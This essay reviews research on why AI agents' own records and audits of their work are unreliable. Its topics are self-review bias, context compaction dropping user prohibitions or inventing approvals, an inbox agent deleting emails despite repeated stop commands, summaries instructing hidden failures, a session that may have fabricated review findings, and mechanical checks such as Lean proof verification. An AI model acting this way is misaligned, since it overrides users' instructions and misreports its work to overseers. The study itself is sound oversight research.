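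When the change was real, a message reporting success rather than failure raised the share of tasks completed from 38% to 49%. When the change had not taken effect, the success message lowered that share from 45% to 28%. Relying on the record therefore helped when the record was accurate. It was always accurate in the unaltered runs, where all 72 changes that the tool had reported as successful were in the database.

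A record can also mislead even when it describes an action accurately. In a second benchmark, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished. In 393 of these (37%), the agent had saved a wrong value and received correct confirmation that the value was saved.

Sensible trust in its own work cannot by itself explain GPT-5's self-attribution bias, because such trust alone would not lower its AUROC, which fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Suppose that a model's own patches work 80% of the time and other patches 50% of the time. The odds that a patch works are then 4 to 1 for its own and 1 to 1 for others, so a rational reviewer would multiply the odds for each of its own patches by 4. This would raise every rating but leave the patches in the same order, and AUROC depends only on order. The rating scale might explain part of the fall, because good patches already rated near the top have little room to rise, so a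 general increase can narrow or close the gap between them and bad patches.

Self-conditioning is also hard to justify as sensible trust. A history full of wrong totals is a reason to take more care, but models without a reasoning mode became less accurate when given one.

Other evidence fits either explanation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models tended to keep a first answer they could see, provided it was their own. The paper attributes this to a drive for self-consistency, which would be useful if first answers are usually right. Chen and colleagues planted false claims in mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-72B had otherwise solved. The model adopted about 83% of the claims when they were in its own thoughts, but almost none when they came from a user, a tool or a memory block. Its own thoughts had led to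 the right answer on those problems before, so some trust in them was reasonable.

An experiment could separate trust from bias by varying the model's track record. Before each review, the transcript would show test results for ten of the model's earlier patches, nine of which would have passed in one version and one in the other. The model would then review a new patch it had written, placed either in its own turn or in a user's message, with the rest of the text identical.

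Layout would need a separate control, because Chen and colleagues found that repeating a wrong step in brackets, without giving it a new role, doubled the rate at which Qwen identified it.

Leniency that came from sensible trust would disappear after nine failures, whereas a biased model would still judge the patch less strictly when it appeared in its own turn.

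## What is lost when a model rewrites its own record

If a model judges its own work too leniently, someone can still correct the judgment by rereading the evidence. Compaction can make this impossible, because once the original is gone, even an impartial auditor cannot recover what the summary left out.

### How compaction works

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe how most coding agents handle a full context. The process usually runs like this:

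1. The context reaches a set share of its limit, typically 90% to 95%.
2. The harness asks a model, normally the one doing the task, to summarize the work so far.
3. The harness discards the old messages and starts a new context from its standing instructions and the summary. Some products also keep the user's first request or the latest messages word for word.
4. The agent carries on. The next time the context fills, the model summarizes its earlier summary together with whatever has happened since.

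After two rounds, the agent's account of the start of the session is a summary of a summary.

The summary usually contains plans as well as events. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agents and found instructions to include decisions or next steps in 21 of them. The model therefore has to work out what to do next while summarizing, and the agent later reads those conclusions alongside the facts.

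Some systems also remove the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic's interface lets developers clear old reasoning and tool results, and the open-source harness Pi doesn't show the reasoning to the model that writes the summary. When Salle and colleagues deleted all earlier reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on replicating three machine-learning papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did no worse.

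In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) traced a decision that disappeared this way. A user asked a coding agent running on the small open model Qwen3.8-27B to find out why text copied from a terminal contained stray spaces and line breaks, and to fix one case. In its reasoning, the agent worked out that it could intercept the program's own copy function and decided to do so. Then the harness compacted the session and kept none of that reasoning. The agent built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the approach it had chosen earlier was impossible.

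Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction. With compaction switched off, the agent followed its plan in all 15 runs. With Pi's standard summary it did so in 13 of 35. The researchers' own method keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible text word for word, and lets the agent search the full session. With that method it followed the plan in 24 of 35.

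A newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, never followed the plan in 20 runs with the standard summary. In every summary, it had recast the session as a finished investigation that found no way to intercept the copying. With a version of the researchers' method that gave no access to the old reasoning, it followed the plan in 14 of 20 runs. These results all come from one coding session, and the researchers were testing their own product. However, they registered their main tests in advance and used scorers who did not know which method each run had used.

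The agent could still have reread the program's code and found that the copy function was available to it, but it had no similar way to find out that it had once decided to use that function.

### A limit on every summary

A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, covers all cases of this kind. If someone makes B from A, and someone else makes C from B without looking at A, then C contains no more information about A than B does. With the original session as A, the summary as B and an audit's verdict as C:

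I(original; verdict) ≤ I(original; summary)

Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half of all users tell an agent to wait for approval and half tell it to go ahead. Learning which instruction a user gave provides one bit of information. If the summary omits the instruction and is otherwise the same in both cases, it contains zero bits about which one the user gave, and so does any verdict a model reaches from the summary alone.

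The theorem applies only if the summary is the auditor's only source of information about the original. Messages the harness kept, files on disk and the user's memory are other sources. Salle and colleagues think this is why compaction does so little harm on standard tests, where an agent can recover most of its progress by rereading its files. Compacting much earlier barely changed the scores of the two longest-context models for which they had useful data. But a user's instructions often exist only in the context.

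### The inbox agent

Summer Yue works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team. In February 2026, she asked an OpenClaw agent, an open-source assistant running on her own computer, to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to," according to her post, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

The routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on Yue's real inbox the agent started deleting emails. She wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", one minute apart, and the agent kept deleting them. She said she had to run to the computer as if she were defusing a bomb. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent deleted her entire inbox.

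Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. This is plausible but unconfirmed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after three new messages telling it to stop, unless the harness was slow to pass them on.

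Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b. They told the agent to suggest email deletions but wait for permission, let the harness compact the session at 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue" that gave no permission. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them.

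Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule about waiting. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries lost the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 whose summaries kept it (8%). When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

An audit could achieve little given these figures. Suppose half of all users give a rule asking the agent to wait, and summaries keep the rule a quarter of the time, never invent it, and otherwise don't differ between the two groups of users. The total variation distance between the two groups' summaries is 0.25, so the best possible auditor would be right 62.5% of the time about whether a user had given the rule.

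### Which instructions disappear

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different standing instructions into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions. On average, the summaries and other shortened versions kept 17% of them. In the tool-using sessions, retention reached about 90% when the context was 10,000 tokens, and it fell as the context grew to 100,000. Calling the instruction important raised retention from 24% to 38% for one of the systems that shortened the context.

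The 17% is probably too pessimistic for leading models in ordinary use. Most of the compactors were small open models or simple text-shortening methods, and the researchers had stitched together many of the sessions from shorter ones. Salle and colleagues studied 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 requirements before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of those requirements according to one judge model and 75.5% according to another.

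Summaries dropped 6.2% of requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without the prohibitions. An audit that found the user's goals intact would therefore be weak evidence that the prohibitions had survived.

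Repeated compaction makes this worse. In another test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet and no wrapping the existing version. Summaries omitted an average of 0.92 of these rules after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth, even though the compaction prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Some agents broke the rules, but they had started before the first compaction, so the omissions can't explain why they began.

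### Rules and approvals that nobody gave

A summary can also add instructions. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied handoff summaries, which an agent writes at compaction for its successor. The agents worked on invented office and coding tasks, each with a separate ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. The successor received only the standing instructions and the summary, not the user's request. Chu could therefore compare each summary with the ledger, then rerun the successor from the same point with a suspect sentence replaced by harmless filler.

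On new tasks, two AI readers confirmed an unsupported restriction in 1.2% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b, and an unsupported approval in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because the readers saw only summaries that a program had flagged. The labels are also uncertain, since a human check of 60 items matched the AI readers' labels on only 78% of them.

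In one case, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and withdrew his approval two steps later. The summary stated that he had approved it conditionally. The successor renamed the folder in two of four runs with that summary, and in none when Chu replaced that sentence.

Across two sets of such cases, replacing the false approvals reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, while replacing other sentences instead resulted in 25. Successors that received the full history took no unauthorized actions. Chu decided to combine the two sets only after seeing the results, and in a later set the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. The evidence that successors act on invented approvals is good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

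There is much less evidence that successors obey invented *restrictions*. In the test Chu planned in advance, successors asked for permission in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 with the restriction replaced. If the replacement had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large 58% of the time. A follow-up found a drop from 121 to 106 in 156 runs, but the result depended on a few tasks.

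Many of these restrictions arose after an agent asked to publish to the wrong place and was refused. The agent then wrote in its summary that publishing needed approval, but did not name the place where it was allowed. Without that name, the successor still had reason to ask even after the restriction was deleted. When Chu added the true permission, requests fell to 43 of 148.

Vague wording in the standing instructions also contributed to unsupported restrictions in the summaries. Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" with one that required approval only for actions named in the rules or the user's request. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%.

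Larger models have written worse instructions in their own summaries. According to Chu, OpenAI flagged instructions to hide failures, or to invent missing data without disclosing it, in 2.15% of the summaries one model wrote during training and 0.27% of another's. OpenAI says better grading lowered this rate in later training.

Invented decisions can also spread through shared files. In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Philip Ward (2026) describes a system he built at work in which agents save notes for later agents. While watching an agent's reasoning, he saw a line very close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way." He had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. An earlier agent had written the line into a shared document, and the agent he was watching didn't know where it had come from.

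Ward writes that this has happened a few times, and that he can't know how often he has missed it. In his experience, agents will challenge a stale or mistaken note but defer to one that carries his name. An agent reading the note could have noticed that the decision was bad, but nothing in the file showed that Ward had never made it, and he corrected it from memory.

### Checking a summary while its sources still exist

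The best time to check a summary is just before the harness discards the original. Min and Chen's method for this, source-judged compaction, splits a new summary into entries and retrieves relevant passages from the tool results. A judge model then estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those results or from the previous summary. The method deletes entries that score too low and leaves the rest unchanged.

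They first used the judge to examine 667 summaries that OpenClaw's compactor had produced:

| Section of the summary | Entries | Without an identifiable source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

These are upper estimates, because the judge tends to reject doubtful entries. They are also not error rates, because an entry can be sensible without having a source. To-dos, for example, usually have no source because they are the model's own plans.

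Unsupported plans did cause failures, though. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs to the action responsible, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out an entry in a summary. No tool result supported 22 of those entries, and tool results contradicted another three. In one run, the user had asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became an instruction to send the friend the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

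Removing unsupported entries raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%, depending on the model and the test. But the method can only delete, so it would not have restored Yue's instruction to a summary that had left it out. It also accepts the previous summary as a source, so a false entry that the judge misses once can serve as its own evidence the next time.

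The method does not count the user's original request as a source, because in these tests the request always stays in the context. If a harness discards the user's messages, the method would have to count the request as a source, or it could delete accurate copies of the user's rules.

### Documents that change a little at each edit

The same kind of loss occurs when a model rewrites a user's files. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured it in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 fields of work, from accounting and crystallography to recipes and sheet music. They gave 19 models real documents and pairs of instructions in which the second should undo the first. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the final ledger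 matches the original.

To compare the two versions, the researchers wrote a program for each field that extracts the content and scores the match. For a recipe, ingredients count for 40%, steps for 40% and tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but writing it as 0.2 kilograms doesn't. Each test ran for 20 edits, or 10 round trips:

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
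|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost about 25% on average, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Giving models tools to edit files and run code made the results slightly worse in the four cases tested.

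Sudden drops, in which a single round trip lowered a document's score by at least 10 points, accounted for roughly 80% of the total loss. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one in 38% of its runs. So a user may check a few edits, find them perfect, and still end up with a badly damaged file. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly altered it, which is probably harder to notice.

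Each edit took place in a new session that contained only the current files. A model making the tenth edit could flag 800 grams of butter in a recipe as implausible, but it could not tell from the file that an earlier edit had changed 200 grams to 220.

In May 2026, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described the benchmark as a stress test and noted that commercial products can reduce such damage with checks and specialized tools. Newer models may also lose less. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, and the versions Laban and colleagues tested are only 16 months apart.

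### A faulty summary that passes its audit

Suppose a user writes, "Suggest which of these 300 invoices to archive. Don't archive any until I confirm." The agent suggests 40, and the user replies, "Good, carry on with the rest." Then the context fills up and the model writes a summary:

| What happened | What the summary contains |
|---|---|
| The user asked for suggestions about 300 invoices | Goal: archive old invoices, 300 to review |
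| The user prohibited archiving without confirmation | Nothing |
| The agent suggested 40 invoices | 40 invoices identified |
| The user told the agent to carry on with the rest | User approved the 40 |
| The agent had yet to review the other 260 | Next: archive the 40, then review 260 |

The agent archives the 40 invoices and reports archiving them "as approved". The user asks whether they ever approved that. The agent checks the tool results, which show that it archived 40 invoices, and the summary, which contains an approval for the same 40. It finds no contradiction and answers that the user approved it.

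Reading the summary more carefully would not have helped, because it could have been identical if the user had approved the 40 invoices. Later events matched the summary, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy because the agent based its actions on it.

### What keeping the original would change

If the harness had kept the user's two messages, the agent could have searched them for an approval. It would have found only "Good, carry on with the rest" and a clear instruction not to archive anything until the user confirmed. Someone might still read "Good" as confirmation, but they would be interpreting the user's own words.

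The two messages total 20 words, so the harness could easily have left them in the context. In many agent sessions, users write only a small part of the transcript. The tool-using sessions in Wang and colleagues' test averaged 9 user turns out of about 120.

Wang and colleagues tested a similar remedy. A small model reads each user message, copies any standing instructions to a separate list, and adds the list to every summary. The list preserved 90% to 95% of the instructions. On test questions with two possible answers, models followed the instructions 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% of the time with the summary alone. The small model can still miss or misstate an instruction. A harness that copied the messages exactly would avoid both errors.

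Restoring a true statement may not be enough if a false one remains beside it. Chu planted false approvals in summaries, and successors took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the true permissions to the summary reduced this only to 42 runs, but replacing the false approval reduced it to 1. An auditor with the original text should therefore correct the summary as well as answer the user's question.

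A copy on disk is useful only if someone consults it. Salle and colleagues saved the whole session to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This didn't improve the agents' scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper replications fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent at work has little reason to search a file for a prohibition that its summary doesn't mention, though a user's question about a particular approval would give it a reason. The copy must also be append-only, so that the agent can't rewrite it along with the summary.

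For documents, a harness can save each version before the model edits it, and a program can list every difference. This works well for small edits. But when a model splits a ledger and merges it again, nearly every line may move, and the real errors are hard to find among the harmless changes. Laban and colleagues found that general measures of similarity, including GPT-5.4 acting as a judge, explained at most 25% of the variation in the scores from their specialized programs. A program that matched the ledger's transactions regardless of order would find each one that the model had dropped or altered.

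## Is a fresh copy or a different model independent enough?

A user who distrusts a model's audit of its own work can paste the work into a new session or send it to another company's model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes independence of context, where the reviewer hasn't seen the conversation that produced the work, from independence of model, where a different model does the review. An audit of a transcript may also need independence of evidence, which means access to a source outside the transcript, such as the original file or a new run of the tests.

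Neither a new session of the same model nor a different model that reads the whole transcript has any new evidence unless someone supplies it. The new session has the same training despite its fresh context, and the different model was trained differently but is reading the same conversation.

### Any reader inherits the gaps

The argument from identical transcripts applies to every auditor, whether the same model, a different model or a person. In the example of the 40 invoices, another company's model reading the summary would find the same false approval and nothing to contradict it.

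*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested a mild version of this. The researchers wrote each tool output in two versions, one with a disclosure and one without it. One shortened output reported that an archive search had found 20 documents for 1920, and a research assistant answered that these were all of them. A second model, acting as a verifier, then judged whether the output the assistant had seen supported its answer. The verifiers reversed most of their verdicts when they received the fuller outputs, though one group of outputs was a partial exception. They could evidently judge the answers once they had the missing information.

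Reviewers can also miss evidence they do have. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) planted one visible defect in each of 24 reports by agents that manage computer networks. In some, a later observation contradicted an earlier one. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24, along with six sound reports. Larger models might have done better.

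Readers of an agent's record also overrate their evidence, as Dai and colleagues found with three model examiners. Only 69%, 41% and 48% of the examiners' citations had support beyond the agent's own word, even counting tool output that the harness had filed. The wording of the question also mattered. When the harness had added an invented sentence to the record, one examiner flagged it in all 14 cases if asked about it directly, but quoted it as the agent's own report in all 14 if asked only what had happened.

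A fresh context should reduce self-attribution bias because the work no longer appears in the model's own turn. But it can also remove evidence, since a reviewer who sees only the finished work can't tell whether the user asked for it.

### Thirty artifacts and 150 planted errors

Song had earlier tested fresh sessions in *Cross-Context Review*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and then planted five errors in each. One error made a function that counts business days treat Saturday as a working day. The same model reviewed the results under four conditions, three times each.

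Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision, the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error, with recall, the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reviewer that reports four problems, one of them a planted error, has a precision of 25%. If there were five planted errors, its recall is 20% and its F1 is 22%. Song calculated all three measures for each review and then averaged them:

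| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, single review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, artifact and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single review in the same session could easily be chance (p = 0.26). It also missed nearly three quarters of the planted errors.

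Even the significant result may be partly due to the instructions. For the second review, Song told the model to concentrate on parts it had not pointed out before. If Song scored only the second list, as the similar number of findings suggests, a model that followed this instruction would have lost credit for errors it had already reported.

Song then added reviewers from other companies. In the first run, a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4, with the same prompt, found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64, or 42.7%.

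This result may reflect GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than a benefit of using a different model, since one GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews. On the 29 artifacts with complete data, Song found that the mixed pair caught 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 76, a difference that could be due to chance.

The comparison may also have given Claude too little credit, because a program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, and 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews in that run were in English. Claude nevertheless found far more errors in that run than in its other two, so 56.7% is one of the best results among the possible pairings. The lowest was 44.7%, compared with 30.0% to 42.7% for two Claude reviews.

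The models differed in what they caught. On code, the fresh Claude session had an F1 of 40.7%, against 29.8% for GPT-5.4 with the same prompt. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored higher, with 40.7% against Claude's 24.5%. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), the model that had built a set of software tasks audited them and noticed that some relied on data nobody had loaded. A different model noticed this too, and also found that the instructions gave a file's location as the desktop while the setup script put it in the Documents folder.

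A different model makes its own mistakes, however. By Song's rough count, 9.4% of the false alarms from other companies' models came from the reviewer's own assumptions. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist.

### The records behind the scores

Before publishing the second study, Song audited the records of all 900 review sessions. The records of the 540 reviews by other companies' models each included a model identifier, a duration and a timestamp. The records of the 360 Claude reviews contained none of the model's raw output. Song had run those reviews through Claude Code, and the host session, the AI session that launched them, had transcribed the results into files. In several runs, all 30 files had the same timestamp.

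In the third run of single reviews in the same session, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. The host session may have pasted genuine reviews into the script or composed the findings itself. Without the raw output, Song could not tell which and excluded the run.

Excluding the run changed a main result. The fresh session was significantly better than all three alternatives with the run included, but only significantly better than the second review with it excluded. The single same-session review had an F1 of 24.5% when all runs were counted. The excluded run scored 19.4%, well below the other two at 25.7% and 28.6%. If its findings were genuine, excluding it made same-session reviews look better than they were.

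The host session also transcribed the Claude records that remain after the exclusion, and Song calls them unverified. The comparison of 28.6% with 21.7% and the 42.7% for two fresh Claude sessions therefore depend entirely on transcribed records. The 56.7% combines a transcribed Claude review with a better-documented one by GPT-5.4. All of these figures are tentative, and the evidence for fresh-context review is weaker than the first version of the study suggested. That version also stated that the fresh session came first in all three runs, but it came first only in the first run.

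### Models that make the same mistakes

A second model helps only when it catches errors the first one missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some wrong options are probably more tempting than others, which would make any test-takers agree more often. But more accurate models agreed more than less accurate ones, even when they came from different companies.

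Errors are particularly harmful when the reviewer shares them. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, that model overstated the accuracy of weaker ones because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Adding more reviewers doesn't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, their votes contain about as much information as this number of independent votes:

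effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while independent judges would probably all be wrong on fewer than one. People disagree on many of the questions, so some of these errors were probably defensible, and the correlation may be lower for clear-cut facts.

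Choosing a reviewer from another company may help less than choosing a more accurate one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two reviewers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r:

shared misses = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

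Suppose each of two reviewers accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim in 1% of cases. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept it in 4.2% of cases. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one reviewer with another that accepts only 5% of false claims lowers it to 2.9%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading each model's verdict from its internal states. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared misses fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, shared misses rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is consistent with Song's result that two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as a mixed pair.

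Even recent models struggle to review code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions* (BOBA; Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, judged programs that they and the others had written. For each wrong program, there was a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Some accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, while the stricter ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

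In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 did far better than this when it rated its own patches in a new session. The pairing may explain much of the difference, because recognizing which requests are hard doesn't help a reviewer when both programs answer the same request. The wrong programs were also ones an agent had already submitted as finished.

### Checks that run something

Cuadron and Gupta also tested a check that doesn't rely on a reviewer's opinion. They gave agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the previous one, and ran hidden tests after every request. Without feedback, the agents completed 51% of the chains. When they were told after each failure only that verification had failed, not what the fault was, and given one chance to repair the code, they completed 59%.

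The agents could run their own tests, but passing those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. This may be because an agent that misunderstands a request writes the same misunderstanding into its test. The hidden tests came from the projects' human developers, so they provided independent evidence.

Tests can't detect problems they don't cover. Cuadron and Gupta note that their tests don't measure what the user intended or whether the code is readable. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a benchmark that had rewarded a program even though the program violated the written acceptance condition. A verifier that ran its own procedures found an input that exposed the fault. Someone still has to decide what the program should do, and only the person who made the request can say whether the tests match the request.

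Rerunning a command is the simplest check on a reported result. If a model wrote that all tests passed and a new run shows three failures, the user has reason to reject the report without consulting another model. The model judge in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reruns calculations that take little compute when a claim looks suspicious and reading can't settle it. Some research faults, such as wrong units or test data that leaked into training, may show up only when somebody recalculates a number from the agent's code and the true data.

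Rerunning a command shows its current result, which may differ from the original one. If someone has since fixed the bug, the tests will pass even if the model invented its original report that they passed. Some commands, such as those that send an email or delete a folder, aren't safe to repeat. A person should decide which commands a checker may rerun, and should investigate when a changed result could have an innocent cause.

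A program can check a quotation by searching the source file for the exact words. This catches even a plausible misquotation, provided the program has the right version of the file and the model hasn't altered it. The search can't detect an unfair paraphrase or the omission of a sentence that reverses the meaning, so a person still has to read the passage in context when something important depends on it.

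A fresh session reviewed a draft of *Cross-Context Review* and found 15 errors, but it missed that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. A later session assigned to verify the references found those errors in the names. For Song's second paper, the references were compared with bibliographic databases, and Song checked any that remained unresolved by hand. Comparing references with databases can confirm that a work exists and who wrote it, but not that it supports the sentence citing it.

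### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics has the strictest mechanical check. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that software normally checks every step of a formal proof down to the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks them.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's Claude, and it ran to about 17 million lines, far too many for a person to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks:

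1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.
2. Dozens of people compiled the proof without errors and obtained the same exported file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported file. It contained only data, so malicious code in the original could not interfere.

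None of these checks required anyone to trust Claude's account of its work. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, both ran the checks with Claude Code, which might have invented the output. But both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the checks, and one independent proof checker took only about 28 minutes on Sutherland's machine. Rubinstein also confirmed a version of about 76,000 lines that Anthropic staff and Claude had posted on 25 November, and all six proof checkers accepted it.

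A single checker can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that received Lean's checkmarks. The logical definition of one text-handling function in Lean gave a different result from its compiled code. The proof used both to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. The trick was visible in the list of the proof's axioms, the assumptions it takes for granted, which included an extra one for trusting the compiled code. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis used an affected version of Lean, but Sutherland found only the three standard axioms, so it didn't use this trick.

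Lean's developers recommend using several separately written checkers because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI helped people find many bugs in proof checkers in 2026. In response, Breitner created con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. It was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

No checker can determine whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. A more practical problem is a correct proof of the wrong theorem. OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with Lean code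 in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed Lean's check could easily assume it did.

People therefore still have to read the statement, which can be a large job. Stating the Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines because Mathlib already contains the definitions it needs, but a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. For a recent AI proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the crucial definitions are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups.

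People also have to work out why a proof is true. By 22 November, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with three AI systems, but it still rested on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright. The Lean check had already settled that the theorem was true. The check would have had the same result if Alpöge had written every line by hand, so it can't show how much of the proof was Claude's.
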